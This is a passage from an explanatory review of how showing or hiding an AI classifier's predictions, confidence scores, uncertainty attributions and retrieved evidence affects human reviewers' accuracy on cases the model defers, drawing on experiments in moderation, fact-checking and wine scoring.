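In both experiments, people did better when the model deferred without revealing its prediction than when it showed it. For the clinicians this was almost bound to happen, because the hidden predictions were wrong nine times out of ten. By the formula above, the fall from 62% to 50% implies that about 23% of the clinicians who would have disagreed with the model switched to its answer. If the model had been right 55% of the time, as is typical for a queue of uncertain cases, showing its predictions would have left clinicians at about 60%, compared with the 55% they scored when it deferred. The calculation is rough, but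 it suggests that when a case needs several answers, showing an uncertain prediction may do less harm than leaving an answer blank.

### What an attribution gives away

If the screen lists "pathetic" and "excuse" as evidence for "violation", the moderator knows what the model predicted even if the label is missing. Showing an ordinary attribution therefore also has the effect of showing the prediction. In Bondi and colleagues' experiment, people who saw both the prediction and the notice that the model was unsure scored about 3 points lower than those who saw only the notice. An attribution shown in similar conditions would have to make up for that loss before it improved on showing the notice alone.

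Most of the experiments on low-confidence cases compared showing reviewers attributions with showing them the prediction and its confidence, so they can't show whether reviewers would have done better without either. A moderation team could find out by adding a group that sees only the comment and the deferral notice. That group could do better or worse than the others, depending on whether moderators are more accurate than the model on comments it is unsure about.

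The clinicians' results matter more for a site that checks each comment against several rules. Suppose the screen shows an attribution for harassment and a deferral notice for threats. The moderator might focus on the highlighted insult and think too little about whether the comment is also a threat. Unmarked words within a single attribution can have a similar effect. For example, highlights shown without a prediction led Carton, Mei and Resnick's participants to miss more toxic comments. Showing evidence for each side while hiding the prediction wouldn't necessarily stop people from reading unmarked text as harmless.

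### Learning to read a confidence score

The screen could show the model's confidence instead of a bare notice, but newcomers tend to find a low score too reassuring. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, estimated how people translate an AI's stated confidence $c$ into their own belief $v$ that it is right:

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Here $b$ is the person's baseline trust and $w$ is her sensitivity to the score. Someone who trusted every score exactly as stated would have $b = 0$ and $w = 1$. At the start of the experiment, $b$ averaged 0.60 and $w$ averaged 0.69. A typical newcomer would therefore treat a stated 95% as about 93%, which is nearly correct, but would treat the 55% on the "pathetic excuse" comment as about 68%.

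People can learn to correct for this. In the experiment, 200 participants watched moving dots of different colours for one second, then saw which colour an AI considered most common and how confident it was. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out whether their judgement was correct. The AI was right half the time, and there were equal numbers of dots of each colour, so only the confidence score could help them.

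| How the AI stated its confidence | Accuracy in first 10 trials | Accuracy in last 10 of 50 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Centred on 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, so that high confidence meant a likely error | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers explain the learning as small corrections to $b$ and $w$ after each trial, in proportion to the gap between what the person expected and what happened. With the overconfident AI, average baseline trust ($b$) fell from 0.62 to −1.9, so by the end people thought an answer with a stated confidence of 50% had only about a 13% chance of being right. Reversed scores were much harder to learn. In the last 20 trials, 44% of people in that group were still right no more than 60% of the time, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

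A moderator would find learning harder than people did in the experiment. The scores there separated right answers from wrong ones so well that someone who knew the pattern could have been right 97% of the time. Scores between 50% and 70% are far less useful to her. She also seldom finds out whether her decision was correct. A site could provide some feedback by mixing in comments that senior staff have already judged, but it would have to pay for those judgements.

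### Effects that carry over from one case to the next

Withholding advice on some cases can also change how people respond to advice on later ones. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave 455 people eight decisions about personal finance. The AI withheld its advice from one group on two randomly chosen decisions in the middle, and always advised the other group. Neither group learned whether its answers were right.

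Everyone then received advice on the last two decisions. Among people who rated their own financial skills highly, 53.3% accepted it if the AI had sometimes given no advice earlier, compared with 38.2% if it had always given advice. Among the rest, the rates were 68.1% and 73.4%, which did not differ significantly. People who rated their skills highly also reported less mental effort when the AI had sometimes given no advice, and Wolczynski and colleagues offer this as the explanation for their higher acceptance. But they estimate that reduced effort accounts for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points of difference.

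All the advice in that experiment was sound, so accepting more of it was an improvement. On a queue where the model is wrong 45% of the time, accepting more of its advice could easily make reviewers' decisions worse. The carry-over is also a problem for experiments that show each person several displays in turn, as Bondi and colleagues' study did, because a message on one image may affect how the person treats the next.

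The mix of deferred cases can affect judgement even without any message. In Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), *Too Much of the Same*, 226 people classified 150 images of galaxies that a model had deferred as either smooth or not smooth. They classified 72% of the smooth images correctly when half of the images were smooth, but only 62% when 90% were. People who saw the 90% mix made more mistakes when they switched answers after a long run of identical ones, perhaps because they expected a more even mix.

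Deferral can easily send reviewers much more of one class than another. When Pesenti and colleagues removed some examples of one class from a hate-speech classifier's training data, that class's share of the deferred tweets rose from about half to about 90%. They suggest warning reviewers that the mix may be uneven. A team testing explanations should also give every group the same mix of cases, since a new threshold or a retrained model could change reviewers' accuracy even if the explanations had no effect.

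## Explaining why the model is unsure

To decide what to do with a deferred comment, the moderator needs to know why the model is uncertain. The probability can be close to 50% because some words raise it and others lower it, because the comment lacks relevant words, or because it contains a word that was not in the training data.

### Conflict, missing evidence and unfamiliar words

The evidence in the "pathetic excuse" comment conflicts. Two other comments would also reach the moderator if the site used the same invented word weights and a threshold of 0.7. "You would say that, wouldn't you?" contains no weighted words, so the baseline alone gives "violation" a probability of 52%. "Thanks for nothing, you clotwit" ends with an insult that users coined last week. The classifier has no weight for it, so it counts only "thanks" and classifies the comment as acceptable with 69% confidence.

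| Source of doubt | Comment | What an ordinary attribution shows | What the moderator should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting evidence | "A pathetic excuse for an argument, but thanks for the sources." | High scores on both sides | Check which side matters under the site's policy, and escalate if the policy doesn't settle it |
| Too little evidence | "You would say that, wouldn't you?" | Scores of zero for every word | Read the rest of the thread |
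| Unfamiliar input | "Thanks for nothing, you clotwit" | A score for "thanks" and none for the insult | Find out what the word means, and tell the developers about it |

*Flexible Visual Recognition by Evidential Modeling of Confusion and Ignorance* (2023) treats total uncertainty as the sum of confusion and ignorance. Confusion comes from evidence that fits several classes, as when a husky in a photograph could be a dog or a wolf. Ignorance comes from a lack of evidence.

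Either one can produce the same probability of 55%, so *Signed Evidence Flow* (2026) also looks at the total of the supporting and opposing evidence. If the baseline counts as evidence, the total is 3.6 for the "pathetic excuse" comment, but only 0.2 for a comment with one weak word worth 0.1.

A moderator who sees the numbers can tell these two comments apart. Coloured highlights may hide the difference. If the software gave the darkest shade to the strongest word in each comment, the weak word would look as important as "pathetic".

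Unfamiliar words are harder to spot. The attribution leaves "clotwit" unmarked, just as it does "you", and the classifier's confidence may not fall either. The classifier would label "Thanks for the sources, you clotwit" acceptable with 79% confidence, so no moderator would see it. *A Meta-heuristic Approach to Estimate and Explain Classifier Uncertainty* (2023) therefore measures conflict and unfamiliarity separately. Its conflict score is high when an input's features are typical of several classes, and its outlier scores compare how unusual the input is for each class.

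### Attributing the uncertainty itself

An attribution method can explain doubt instead of a prediction if it tracks a different quantity. The usual choice is entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the classes:

$$H(x) = -\sum_c p_c(x)\,\log_2 p_c(x)$$

With two classes, entropy is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when it gives each class 50%. To score a word, the software calculates the entropy for the full comment, deletes the word, runs the model again and subtracts the new entropy from the old:

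$$U_i = H(x) - H(x_{\setminus i})$$

Here $x_{\setminus i}$ is the comment without word $i$. A positive $U_i$ means that the word adds to the model's doubt. A simpler method tracks the confidence in the predicted class $\hat{y}$:

$$S_i = p_{\hat{y}}(x) - p_{\hat{y}}(x_{\setminus i})$$

A negative $S_i$ means that the word holds the confidence down. The two methods give different answers for the "pathetic excuse" comment:

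| Word deleted | New probability of "violation" | Effect on confidence ($S_i$) | Contribution to entropy ($U_i$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| pathetic | 0.25 | +0.30 | 0.18 |
| excuse | 0.43 | +0.12 | 0.01 |
| thanks | 0.75 | −0.20 | 0.18 |
| sources | 0.67 | −0.12 | 0.08 |
| argument | 0.62 | −0.07 | 0.04 |

The confidence scores attribute the doubt to "thanks", "sources" and "argument", the same words that an ordinary attribution lists as counter-evidence, so a moderator who already sees counter-evidence learns nothing new. The entropy scores give "pathetic" and "thanks" equal weight, because removing either word would leave the classifier fairly confident, but in a different answer depending on which word was removed. These scores describe the conflict better, but they don't show which word should determine the label.

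Neither method can explain uncertainty caused by a lack of evidence. Deleting any word from "You would say that, wouldn't you?" leaves the probability at 52%, so every score is zero. The missing information is elsewhere in the thread, and the methods can't identify it by scoring only the words on the screen.

Other methods apply the same idea to different measures of uncertainty. *Unveil Sources of Uncertainty* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and colleagues, 2025) covers models that predict a number together with a range, and uses Shapley values and related rules to divide the width of the range among the input features. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) extends Shapley attributions of entropy to models with several connected outputs, such as a model that checks each comment on a site against several related rules.

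*No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) describes a method that uses several predictions for the same input, such as those from several versions of a model. It computes an ordinary attribution for each prediction and scores every feature by how much its attributions vary. The method might flag "clotwit" if the versions treated the new word differently.

*Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) tests for unfamiliar features more directly, scoring each feature by how badly a reconstruction of the input reproduces it. One version multiplies this error by the feature's importance to the prediction. This weighting makes sense for an odd measurement that the model relied on, but it would give "clotwit" a score of zero because the classifier ignored the word.

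### The 2022 study of uncertain words

In *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Looking Back at Model Explanations*, Chen, Du and Ji (2022) tested the confidence method on BERT and on RoBERTa, a similar language model from 2019. The models classified film reviews, Wikipedia comments and politicians' tweets. In one example, a model correctly called a review positive with a confidence of 69%. Removing "dreadful" and "hard" from the review raised its confidence to 93%. The researchers call such words "uncertain words" and those that support the prediction "important words".

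The researchers scored words by deleting them one at a time, and also by estimating Shapley values from 200 random subsets of the other words. They then deleted the five or ten words with the most negative scores from each of 1,000 texts per dataset, and the model's average confidence rose. This test is partly circular, because the one-at-a-time method already selects words whose deletion raises confidence.

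The uncertain words were often important words for the other class, such as "great" in a review that the model classified as negative. Negations such as "not" and "no" also stood out among the uncertain words but not among the important ones. Highlighting a "not" could help a moderator see which phrase to reread.

Chen, Du and Ji also recruited crowd workers for two guessing tasks. In one, people saw a text with its important words highlighted and guessed the model's label. In the other, they saw the model's label and confidence and guessed whether deleting the uncertain words would raise the confidence. With BERT and the one-at-a-time method, people were right 60% to 67% of the time about labels and 83% to 87% about confidence. Across all models, datasets and methods, the confidence guesses were more accurate in nine of twelve comparisons. The three exceptions all involved the political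 tweets.

The researchers conclude that people understand explanations of uncertainty better than explanations of labels, but the two tasks aren't equally hard. The researchers chose the uncertain words because they lowered the confidence, so the right answer to the second question was probably "yes" nearly every time. Someone who said "yes" without reading the text would have scored well.

The workers liked the explanations, and 71% wanted to see uncertain words as well as important ones, but none of them had to decide whether a prediction was right. The prediction for the film review was correct, but a reviewer who saw "dreadful" and "hard" highlighted might have overridden it.

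Another approach is to describe a change that would alter the model's confidence. For the "pathetic excuse" comment, the explanation could be that the model would be 75% sure of a violation if the user hadn't written "thanks". *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2023) found that such explanations improved people's understanding of a model and their trust in it, compared with no explanation. An earlier version of the paper, *Improving Model Understanding and Trust with Counterfactual Explanations of Model Confidence* (2022), left the effect on decisions to future studies.

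### Describing conflicts between sources

Highlighted words are a poor way to show that two documents disagree. Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, designed a method called CLUE that describes such disagreements in sentences. Its input is a claim and two or three passages of evidence, and a language model must say whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or does neither. CLUE then works as follows:

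1. It calculates the entropy of the model's probabilities for the three answers.
2. It looks at the model's attention, the mechanism that links words to one another, and finds pairs of phrases in different texts with strong links between them.
3. A second language model labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated.
4. The first model receives the three most important pairs and explains how they affect its certainty.

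CLUE prompts the model to discuss these phrases. A second version also reduces the model's attention to all other words as it writes, which the researchers call steering.

Sun and colleagues tested whether the explanations reflect the model's actual uncertainty. They inserted random adjectives and adverbs into the texts, measured how much each one changed the entropy, and checked whether the explanation mentioned it. A faithful explanation should mention the words that change the entropy most. The correlation between a word's effect on the entropy and whether it was mentioned ranged from −0.13 to −0.03 for explanations from an ordinary prompt, from 0.005 to 0.089 for CLUE with a prompt alone, and from 0.020 to 0.102 for CLUE with steering.

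CLUE therefore did better than an ordinary prompt, but a correlation of 0.1 is weak. The explanations also mentioned fewer than half of the phrase pairs the model was told to discuss. The three models in these tests dated from 2024 and had 9 to 14 billion parameters, and the researchers expect larger models to do better.

Twelve people ranked three explanations for each of 40 claims, one from an ordinary prompt and one from each of the two versions of CLUE. Random rankings would therefore have put a CLUE explanation first 67% of the time. For helpfulness, a CLUE explanation came first 73% of the time and the ordinary one 28%. Sun and colleagues say that people preferred CLUE about twice as often, but random rankings would also give that ratio. For overall quality, a CLUE explanation came first 68% of the time, almost exactly as often as by chance. Agreement among the raters was moderate to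 low.

Steering made the explanations more faithful, but people ranked the unsteered version slightly higher for overall quality. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, suggests that the steered explanations left out context readers needed because they stuck closely to phrases that were sometimes only fragments.

CLUE covers only uncertainty that comes from conflicting evidence. The researchers say it leaves out other sources, including insufficient evidence and gaps in the model's knowledge. A reviewer who relied on CLUE might therefore read about a minor disagreement between two passages when the real problem was that neither addressed the claim.

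### Did explanations of doubt improve decisions?

Even a strong preference for CLUE would not have shown that it helps people decide. A later experiment in the thesis did test decisions. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims each. Each claim came with a model's verdict, the model's certainty and two evidence documents that participants could open. The verdict was wrong for half of the claims. In addition, one group read a CLUE explanation of the model's uncertainty, a second read an explanation of its verdict, and a third read only a sentence that repeated the verdict and the certainty.

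Participants chose between using the model's verdict and doing more research. This is closer to a real reviewer's choice between accepting and escalating than the task in most experiments, where participants must assign a label.

| Share of verdicts that people used | Uncertainty explained | Verdict explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 71.4% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Wrong verdicts | 32.1% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
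| Verdicts with certainty below 50% | 45.7% | 50.0% | 43.8% |

The type of explanation had no significant effect on how often people used the verdicts, whether the verdicts were correct or wrong. People who read about the model's uncertainty used slightly fewer wrong verdicts, but also slightly fewer correct ones. If the same rates held on a queue where the model is right 55% of the time, this group would make the appropriate choice in 69.8% of cases, compared with 69.1% in each of the other groups. Participants still rated both kinds of explanation as more helpful than none.

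One of the claims shows why an explanation of the model's uncertainty can be hard to use. The claim was that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without producing the energy needed to build it. The model called this false, with a certainty of 31%. Its uncertainty explanation quoted the words "will 'never generate' the energy invested" from the evidence, and gave their agreement with the claim as a reason for the lower certainty. But according to the full sentence, a professor had *not* said this. The explanation of the verdict quoted a more useful passage, according to which a windmill on a good site could produce that much energy in three years or less.

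The uncertainty explanation may have been accurate, since the fragment could have made the model uncertain. In that case, the reviewer learned that the uncertainty had a bad cause. She could reasonably dismiss the uncertainty, but only after reading the source and working out what had gone wrong. Some participants did use explanations this way, and one reported spotting errors in the AI's logic. Another found the uncertainty explanations "very contradictory and confused".

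People were less likely to open all the evidence documents when they had either kind of explanation. Without one, 83% opened them all, compared with 55% of those who read about the model's uncertainty and 57% of those who read about its verdict. The three groups made about equally good decisions, perhaps because the explanations quoted the documents. With longer documents, a misleading quotation would be harder to catch.

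*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that people respond differently to a language model's uncertainty depending on the level of detail at which it is shown. Marking uncertain words made people agree with the AI more overall but didn't make them better at detecting errors. Marking uncertain relations between pieces of information didn't raise agreement, but people clicked on fewer links and did fewer web searches. The researchers warn that people may rely on the AI's account of its uncertainty instead of checking the answer elsewhere.

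### Reasons for the two leading classes

A simpler response to conflicting evidence is to show the reasons for each of the two most likely answers. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* on beer and book reviews and questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT), with about 100 people in each condition. They chose the cases so that the AI's accuracy, 84% on the reviews and 65% on the LSAT questions, was close to that of people working alone.

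Everyone who worked with the AI saw its answer and confidence. Some saw nothing else, some also saw reasons for that answer, and others saw reasons for the AI's two leading answers, in different colours. In an "adaptive" condition, the reasons for the second answer appeared only when confidence was below a threshold. For the reviews, the reasons were words highlighted by LIME or phrases that one of the researchers picked by hand. For the law school questions, they were short written arguments.

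In one example, the AI wrongly classified a book review as positive, with 62.7% confidence. Because confidence was low, the adaptive display highlighted both the most positive sentence, near the beginning, and the most negative one. Without the second highlight, a reader could have stopped after the positive sentence and missed the negative ending.

As in the reanalysis of the review data, explanations did not significantly improve accuracy, including on the law school questions. On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw reasons for that answer. The adaptive display was no better than confidence alone on any of the three tasks, even when a person had chosen the highlights.

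On low-confidence cases, the adaptive display gave reasons for both answers, and people who saw it followed the AI less often than people who saw reasons for only one. But they still had to work out the right answer themselves, and the second set of reasons may have made them suspicious without helping them decide.

The threshold for low confidence also put the adaptive display at a disadvantage. Bansal and colleagues set it at the AI's median confidence on the reviews, about 89%. Below that, the AI was right on 18 of 25 reviews. If people reject ten more of those predictions at random, they lose about seven correct answers and gain about three. On a queue where the AI is right 55% of the time, they would lose 5.5 and gain 4.5. Extra suspicion would do less harm there, but it would help only if people could tell which predictions to reject.

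The 2019 experiment can't fill this gap, because Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni showed counter-evidence in every question of their review task. People's opinions of the display can't fill it either. On the beer reviews, 70% of people who saw hand-picked adaptive highlights found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its answer and confidence, but the two groups' accuracy was not significantly different.

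### Showing or hiding uncertainty inside an attribution

Uncertainty can also come from a faulty measurement. If a sensor reading could be off by 10%, the attribution for that reading is uncertain too. *Show or Suppress?* (Wang, Zhang and Lim, 2021) compares two ways of dealing with this. One shows a margin of error beside each attribution score. The other suppresses the scores of uncertain features and shifts their weight to more reliable ones.

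They tested both on a system that scored wines from 0 to 100 using five chemical measurements, two of which, alcohol and vinegar taint, were noisy. Suppression adds a penalty to LIME for relying on noisy features and leaves the wine-scoring model unchanged. In one example, it changed LIME's score for alcohol from +2.5 to +1.3 and for vinegar taint from −1.2 to −0.5, while the score for sulphites rose from +0.9 to +1.4.

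The researchers imitated deferral by choosing borderline wines, with scores between 40 and 60. Participants had to accept wines that scored above 50 and reject the rest. The analysis covers 131 people, who each used two displays, with 15 wines per display.

| Attribution display | Correct decisions out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.6 |
| With margins of error | 12.0 |
| Suppressed | 13.9 |
| Suppressed, with margins of error | 13.6 |

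Suppression alone led to significantly more correct decisions than the ordinary display. It also raised trust from 1.35 to 1.92 on a scale from −3 to 3. People's estimates of the wine scores were more accurate with suppression than with margins of error, but not significantly more accurate than with the ordinary display. Margins of error alone slowed people by about three seconds per wine and did not improve their decisions.

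The system was right about all 30 wines, so these results are weaker evidence for suppressing uncertainty than they appear. Anyone who always followed the system would have made 15 correct decisions out of 15, and any display that increased agreement would also have increased accuracy. Suppression raised the share of correct decisions by 8.6 percentage points. If it also made people 8.6 points more likely to follow wrong advice, accuracy would rise by less than 1 point on a queue where the system is right 55% of the time. Wang and colleagues deliberately left the study of wrong advice to future research.

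The interviews before the experiment give another reason for caution. One interviewee preferred suppression because she no longer had to consider the uncertainty and could assume that the system had accounted for it. Margins of error also caused problems. Another interviewee thought that low vinegar taint should count in a wine's favour, although the system had scored it at −0.1. Because the margin of error was 1.0, she felt free to raise her estimate by a full point.

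People may have been too worried about noise with the ordinary display, and suppression might have corrected this. Their own margins of error for the wine scores were about 21% wider than the system's with that display, but about the same with suppression.

But a suppressed attribution no longer describes how the model reached its answer. The model still relied on the noisy alcohol reading, while the display made it look as if it had relied on sulphites. Wang and colleagues told participants about the suppression and let them see the original scores by hovering over the chart, which is much more honest than replacing the scores silently. They also describe a way to retrain the model to rely less on noisy features, so that the prediction and the attribution change together and the display doesn't need to hide anything.

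The original scores can help a reviewer decide what to check in a doubtful case. If the alcohol reading is both noisy and decisive, she can have the alcohol measured again. Suppressing the attribution makes the reading look unimportant, so she may not think to ask for a new measurement.

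## Showing evidence without the model's verdict

Hiding a doubtful prediction can help reviewers, but hiding all of the software's output also removes the evidence it found while making the prediction. A display can instead show this evidence without the prediction. A content moderator, for example, would see the earlier comments in the thread and the relevant clause of the site's policy, but not a label of "violation" or "acceptable".

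In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of display at Google DeepMind. They wanted to know how people can keep checking AI output as it gets harder to judge. Unlike most researchers in this area, they used the model's confidence to choose which cases people reviewed, then compared many displays on those cases.

### An AI fact-checker that hands over its doubtful cases

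The task was to judge whether one sentence from a chatbot's answer was accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from Google's Gemini in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained raters had labelled each one, and their majority view counted as the truth.

The AI fact-checker was a specially trained version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, copied relevant quotes, explained what they implied for each claim, and rated the sentence. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence and discarded outputs in the wrong format, which left about 33 per sentence. They used the most common rating as the AI's answer and the share of remaining runs that gave that rating as its confidence. If 20 of 33 runs rated a sentence "accurate", the confidence was 0.61.

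The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences. People without help were right 75.1% of the time individually, and 80.6% when the researchers took the majority answer for each sentence. The AI was less accurate than people only where its confidence was low. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 0.62 or below, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. Using the majority's answers for those sentences and the AI's for the rest gave an accuracy of 89.3%, significantly better than the AI alone.

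Better review of the 280 sentences could have added only a little more. The AI was right on about 92% of the other 1,638, and reviewers never saw its mistakes there, so even perfect answers on the 280 would have brought overall accuracy to 93.5%. Jain and colleagues also chose the threshold of 0.62 because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain would probably be a little smaller on new ones.

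### What the raters saw

For the second wave, Jain and colleagues divided people into ten separate groups, with an average of 72 in each. Everyone could search the web. One group had no other help, and the rest saw some or all of these parts of the AI's output:

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Search results | The AI's queries, with links and short extracts from the pages |
| Evidence | The quotes that the AI had selected, with their sources |
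| Reasoning | The separate claims, with an explanation of what the evidence implied for each |
| Judgements | A rating of the sentence, and of each claim if the reasoning was on the screen |
| Confidence | A level and a percentage, such as "low (65%)" |

Two groups saw no reasoning, judgements or confidence. One had only the search results, and the other also had the evidence. Six groups saw combinations that included at least one of these three: reasoning, judgements or confidence. The last group saw a "debate" of two full outputs without confidence scores, one with the case that the sentence was accurate and the other with the case that it wasn't.

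Jain and colleagues' sample display includes the claim that strawberries provide a significant portion of the recommended daily vitamin C. According to one quote, adults need 40 mg a day, and according to another, strawberries contain 58.8 mg per 100 g. The AI's reasoning uses these two figures and rates the claim accurate. But it doesn't mention a third quote, which gives the general range as 5 to 50 mg. The claim may still be true, but a reader has to see the quotes to learn that the sources disagree.

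### Only the evidence display improved accuracy

The next table gives individual accuracy on the 280 low-confidence sentences, so each person's rating counts separately.

| Shown to the rater | All 280 | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI output | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
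| Search results, evidence, reasoning and judgements | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Debate | 64.9% | No significant change | No significant change |

The 45% is calculated from the other two figures in its row. For people without AI output, one chart caption in the paper gives 69.3% and the statistical appendix gives 67.3%, but only 67.3% fits the split between right and wrong answers.

Search results with evidence were the only display that significantly raised overall accuracy. People did 8 points better when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and judgements helped more when the AI was right, but people made many more errors when it was wrong. If the same effects held on a queue where the model is right 55% of the time, the evidence would raise accuracy by 5.5 points and the fuller display by less than 1 point.

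The harm from the fuller display is better supported than the overall benefit of evidence. The harm was highly significant (p < 0.001) and occurred even though the screen warned people in several places that the AI's output could be misleading. Adding the confidence score didn't prevent it. The benefit had a p-value of 0.023, the lowest of nine comparisons with the unassisted group, so chance could have played a part. The evidence display was not significantly better than most of the other displays. With groups of this size, a loss of around 5 points on the AI's wrong answers could also have gone undetected.

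Showing evidence without the verdict may have been safer because the AI can find sound quotes and still reach the wrong verdict. Jain and colleagues sorted the sentences by whether the AI's final rating was right, so the wrong group includes any sentences for which the AI found good quotes but misjudged them. Someone who sees those quotes can still rate the sentence correctly.

The display was still not neutral. The AI had chosen the quotes in a run that reached its majority answer, so a reader could often guess the verdict from them. This may be one reason why the evidence helped more when the AI was right.

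The debate display didn't increase over-reliance, but it also didn't help people follow the AI when it was right. Jain and colleagues point out that they had not trained the model to argue both sides, and that this display had twice as much text as the next longest. Many people may have ignored it. Bansal and colleagues' adaptive display, which gave reasons for two answers, also failed to raise accuracy.

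All the displays slowed people down, and search results alone took the longest. The researchers asked people to avoid skipping sentences and scored "can't confidently assess" as a wrong answer. A real reviewer might have escalated those sentences, and the experiment can't show whether evidence would help her decide when to escalate.

### The whole system, and what practice changed

Jain and colleagues repeated the evidence condition with 264 people, including some earlier participants, to get enough ratings per sentence for a majority vote and find out how much evidence could improve the whole system. On the 280 sentences, individuals were now right 75.1% of the time and the majority 84.5%. With the majority answers, the whole system's accuracy rose to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when people had no help.

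The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the evidence, because the unassisted ratings came from the first wave, when people were newer to the task, while many who saw the evidence may have had practice. The last wave compared practised raters with and without help at the same time, with about 470 people per group. The table shows accuracy on all 1,918 sentences, using the AI's answers where it was confident and the human majority's answers elsewhere.

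| Who rated the 280 doubtful sentences | Accuracy of the whole system |
|---|---|
| The AI | 87.7% |
| First wave, no AI output | 89.3% |
| Repeat of the evidence condition | 91.3% |
| Last wave, no AI output | 90.3% |
| Last wave, search results and evidence | 90.5% |
| Last wave, reasoning and judgements added | 89.3% |
| Last wave, confidence added as well | 88.9% |

Within the last wave, showing evidence added 0.2 points, or about four sentences. The majority votes in that wave were based on fewer ratings per sentence, so its figures aren't directly comparable with those above. But practice probably explains much of the earlier rise from 89.3% to 91.3%.

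Individual ratings show the same pattern. On the 280 sentences, unassisted people in the last wave were right 74.1% of the time, up from 67.3% in the second wave. Practice, some of it on other teams' fact-checking tasks, had therefore improved their accuracy about as much as evidence had improved newcomers' accuracy. Evidence made no significant difference in the last wave.

Once people had practised, the fullest display made them less accurate. Those who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning, judgements and confidence were right 70.0% of the time, significantly less often than those who worked without the display (74.1%). Better reviewers can lose more accuracy by moving towards the judgements of a model that is right only 60.5% of the time. A moderation team that tested such a display on new recruits could find it harmless, and then lose accuracy as the recruits gained experience.

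Motivation may reduce the benefit of evidence too. In a side experiment, people could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. Those without AI output scored 68.9% and those with evidence scored 72.4%, a difference that was no longer significant. Even with the bonus, the fuller display still made people's ratings significantly less accurate when the AI was wrong.

Jain and colleagues conclude that the best form of help keeps changing. Members of the team have since left Google DeepMind to continue this line of research at Sampura Research, a nonprofit with an initial grant of $11 million.

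### Retrieved evidence is not a feature attribution

One of the example sentences in Jain and colleagues' paper says that phosphorus and nitrogen "act as fertilizers for algae". A feature attribution could show that the word "fertilizers" pushed the model towards "accurate", but it wouldn't teach the reader anything about algae. A quote from a biology website could show whether the sentence is accurate, even to someone who didn't know the model's prediction.

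An attribution contains only information already in the input and the model, so it can't help an ideal reviewer who has both. Retrieved evidence can add facts from outside the input, so this limit doesn't apply to it. The success of the evidence display therefore doesn't show whether attributions work, especially since none of Jain and colleagues' ten groups saw one.

Attributions and quotes also need different checks. An attribution has to be faithful to the model, whereas a quote can be useful even if the model did not use it, as long as it is genuine, relevant and from a reliable source. The fact-checker's software could guarantee only that the quotes were genuine. Jain and colleagues warned people that the evidence might still be untrustworthy, insufficient or irrelevant.

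Evidence could help the moderator most with the comments in her queue where an attribution is least useful. The software could retrieve the comment that "You would say that, wouldn't you?" replies to, and it could find other posts that use the new insult in "Thanks for nothing, you clotwit". For the "pathetic excuse" comment, the best evidence might be the policy's clause on harsh words about arguments. The moderator could look all of this up herself, just as the raters could search the web, so the software would mainly save her work and find things she might not think to look for.

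### What other experiments found about evidence

In Warren and colleagues' experiment on explanations of uncertainty, participants most often named the evidence documents as their most useful source, whether the AI was right or wrong and whether or not they had an explanation. People who trusted the AI more relied more on its explanations, while those who trusted it less relied more on the documents. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports that participants often used the documents to catch explanations that were persuasive but misleading.

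The experiment always showed the AI's verdict, so it doesn't test evidence alone. An early trial for the same study suggests what might happen without a verdict. Three people had unlimited time to decide whether claims were true, and they often read the documents and paid little attention to the AI. Warren and colleagues wanted to study how people judge the AI, so they instead asked participants whether to use its prediction and set a five-minute limit. The original behaviour might have suited a site whose only goal is correct decisions.

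*To Believe or Not To Believe* found that a language model's explanations led people to miss errors in an AI's answers. People seemed to rely on the explanations even more when the answers were long. They did better with passages retrieved by an ordinary search method, which let them check the answers about as well as they could with the full document, and faster. The passages saved time because the alternative was to read the whole document, whereas Jain and colleagues' displays added text to a single sentence.

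### Learning to guide

Banerjee, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Learning to Guide Human Experts via Personalized Large Language Models*, propose an approach called learning to guide, which leaves out the verdict on every case, not only the doubtful ones. The software describes the features of a case that matter for the decision, and a person always decides. For a chest X-ray, the guidance would be a short description of the visible signs of disease.

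Banerjee and colleagues have two objections to ordinary deferral. People may follow the model too readily when it gives an answer, and when it defers, they have no help with the hardest cases. The last wave of Jain and colleagues' study weakens the second objection, because practised people did as well without help as with evidence. The proposed solution to the first is also incomplete, because a description can reveal the diagnosis, as when a doctor reads "opacity typical of pneumonia" and knows what the software predicted.

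Their method, SLOG, adapts a model that already writes captions for images:

1. The model writes guidance for a small set of images.
2. People rate how useful the guidance is for the decision.
3. A second model learns to predict these ratings, so that people don't have to rate everything.
4. The first model trains further, using the predicted ratings as a guide.

The last step minimises

$$\text{loss} = E - \lambda\,Q$$

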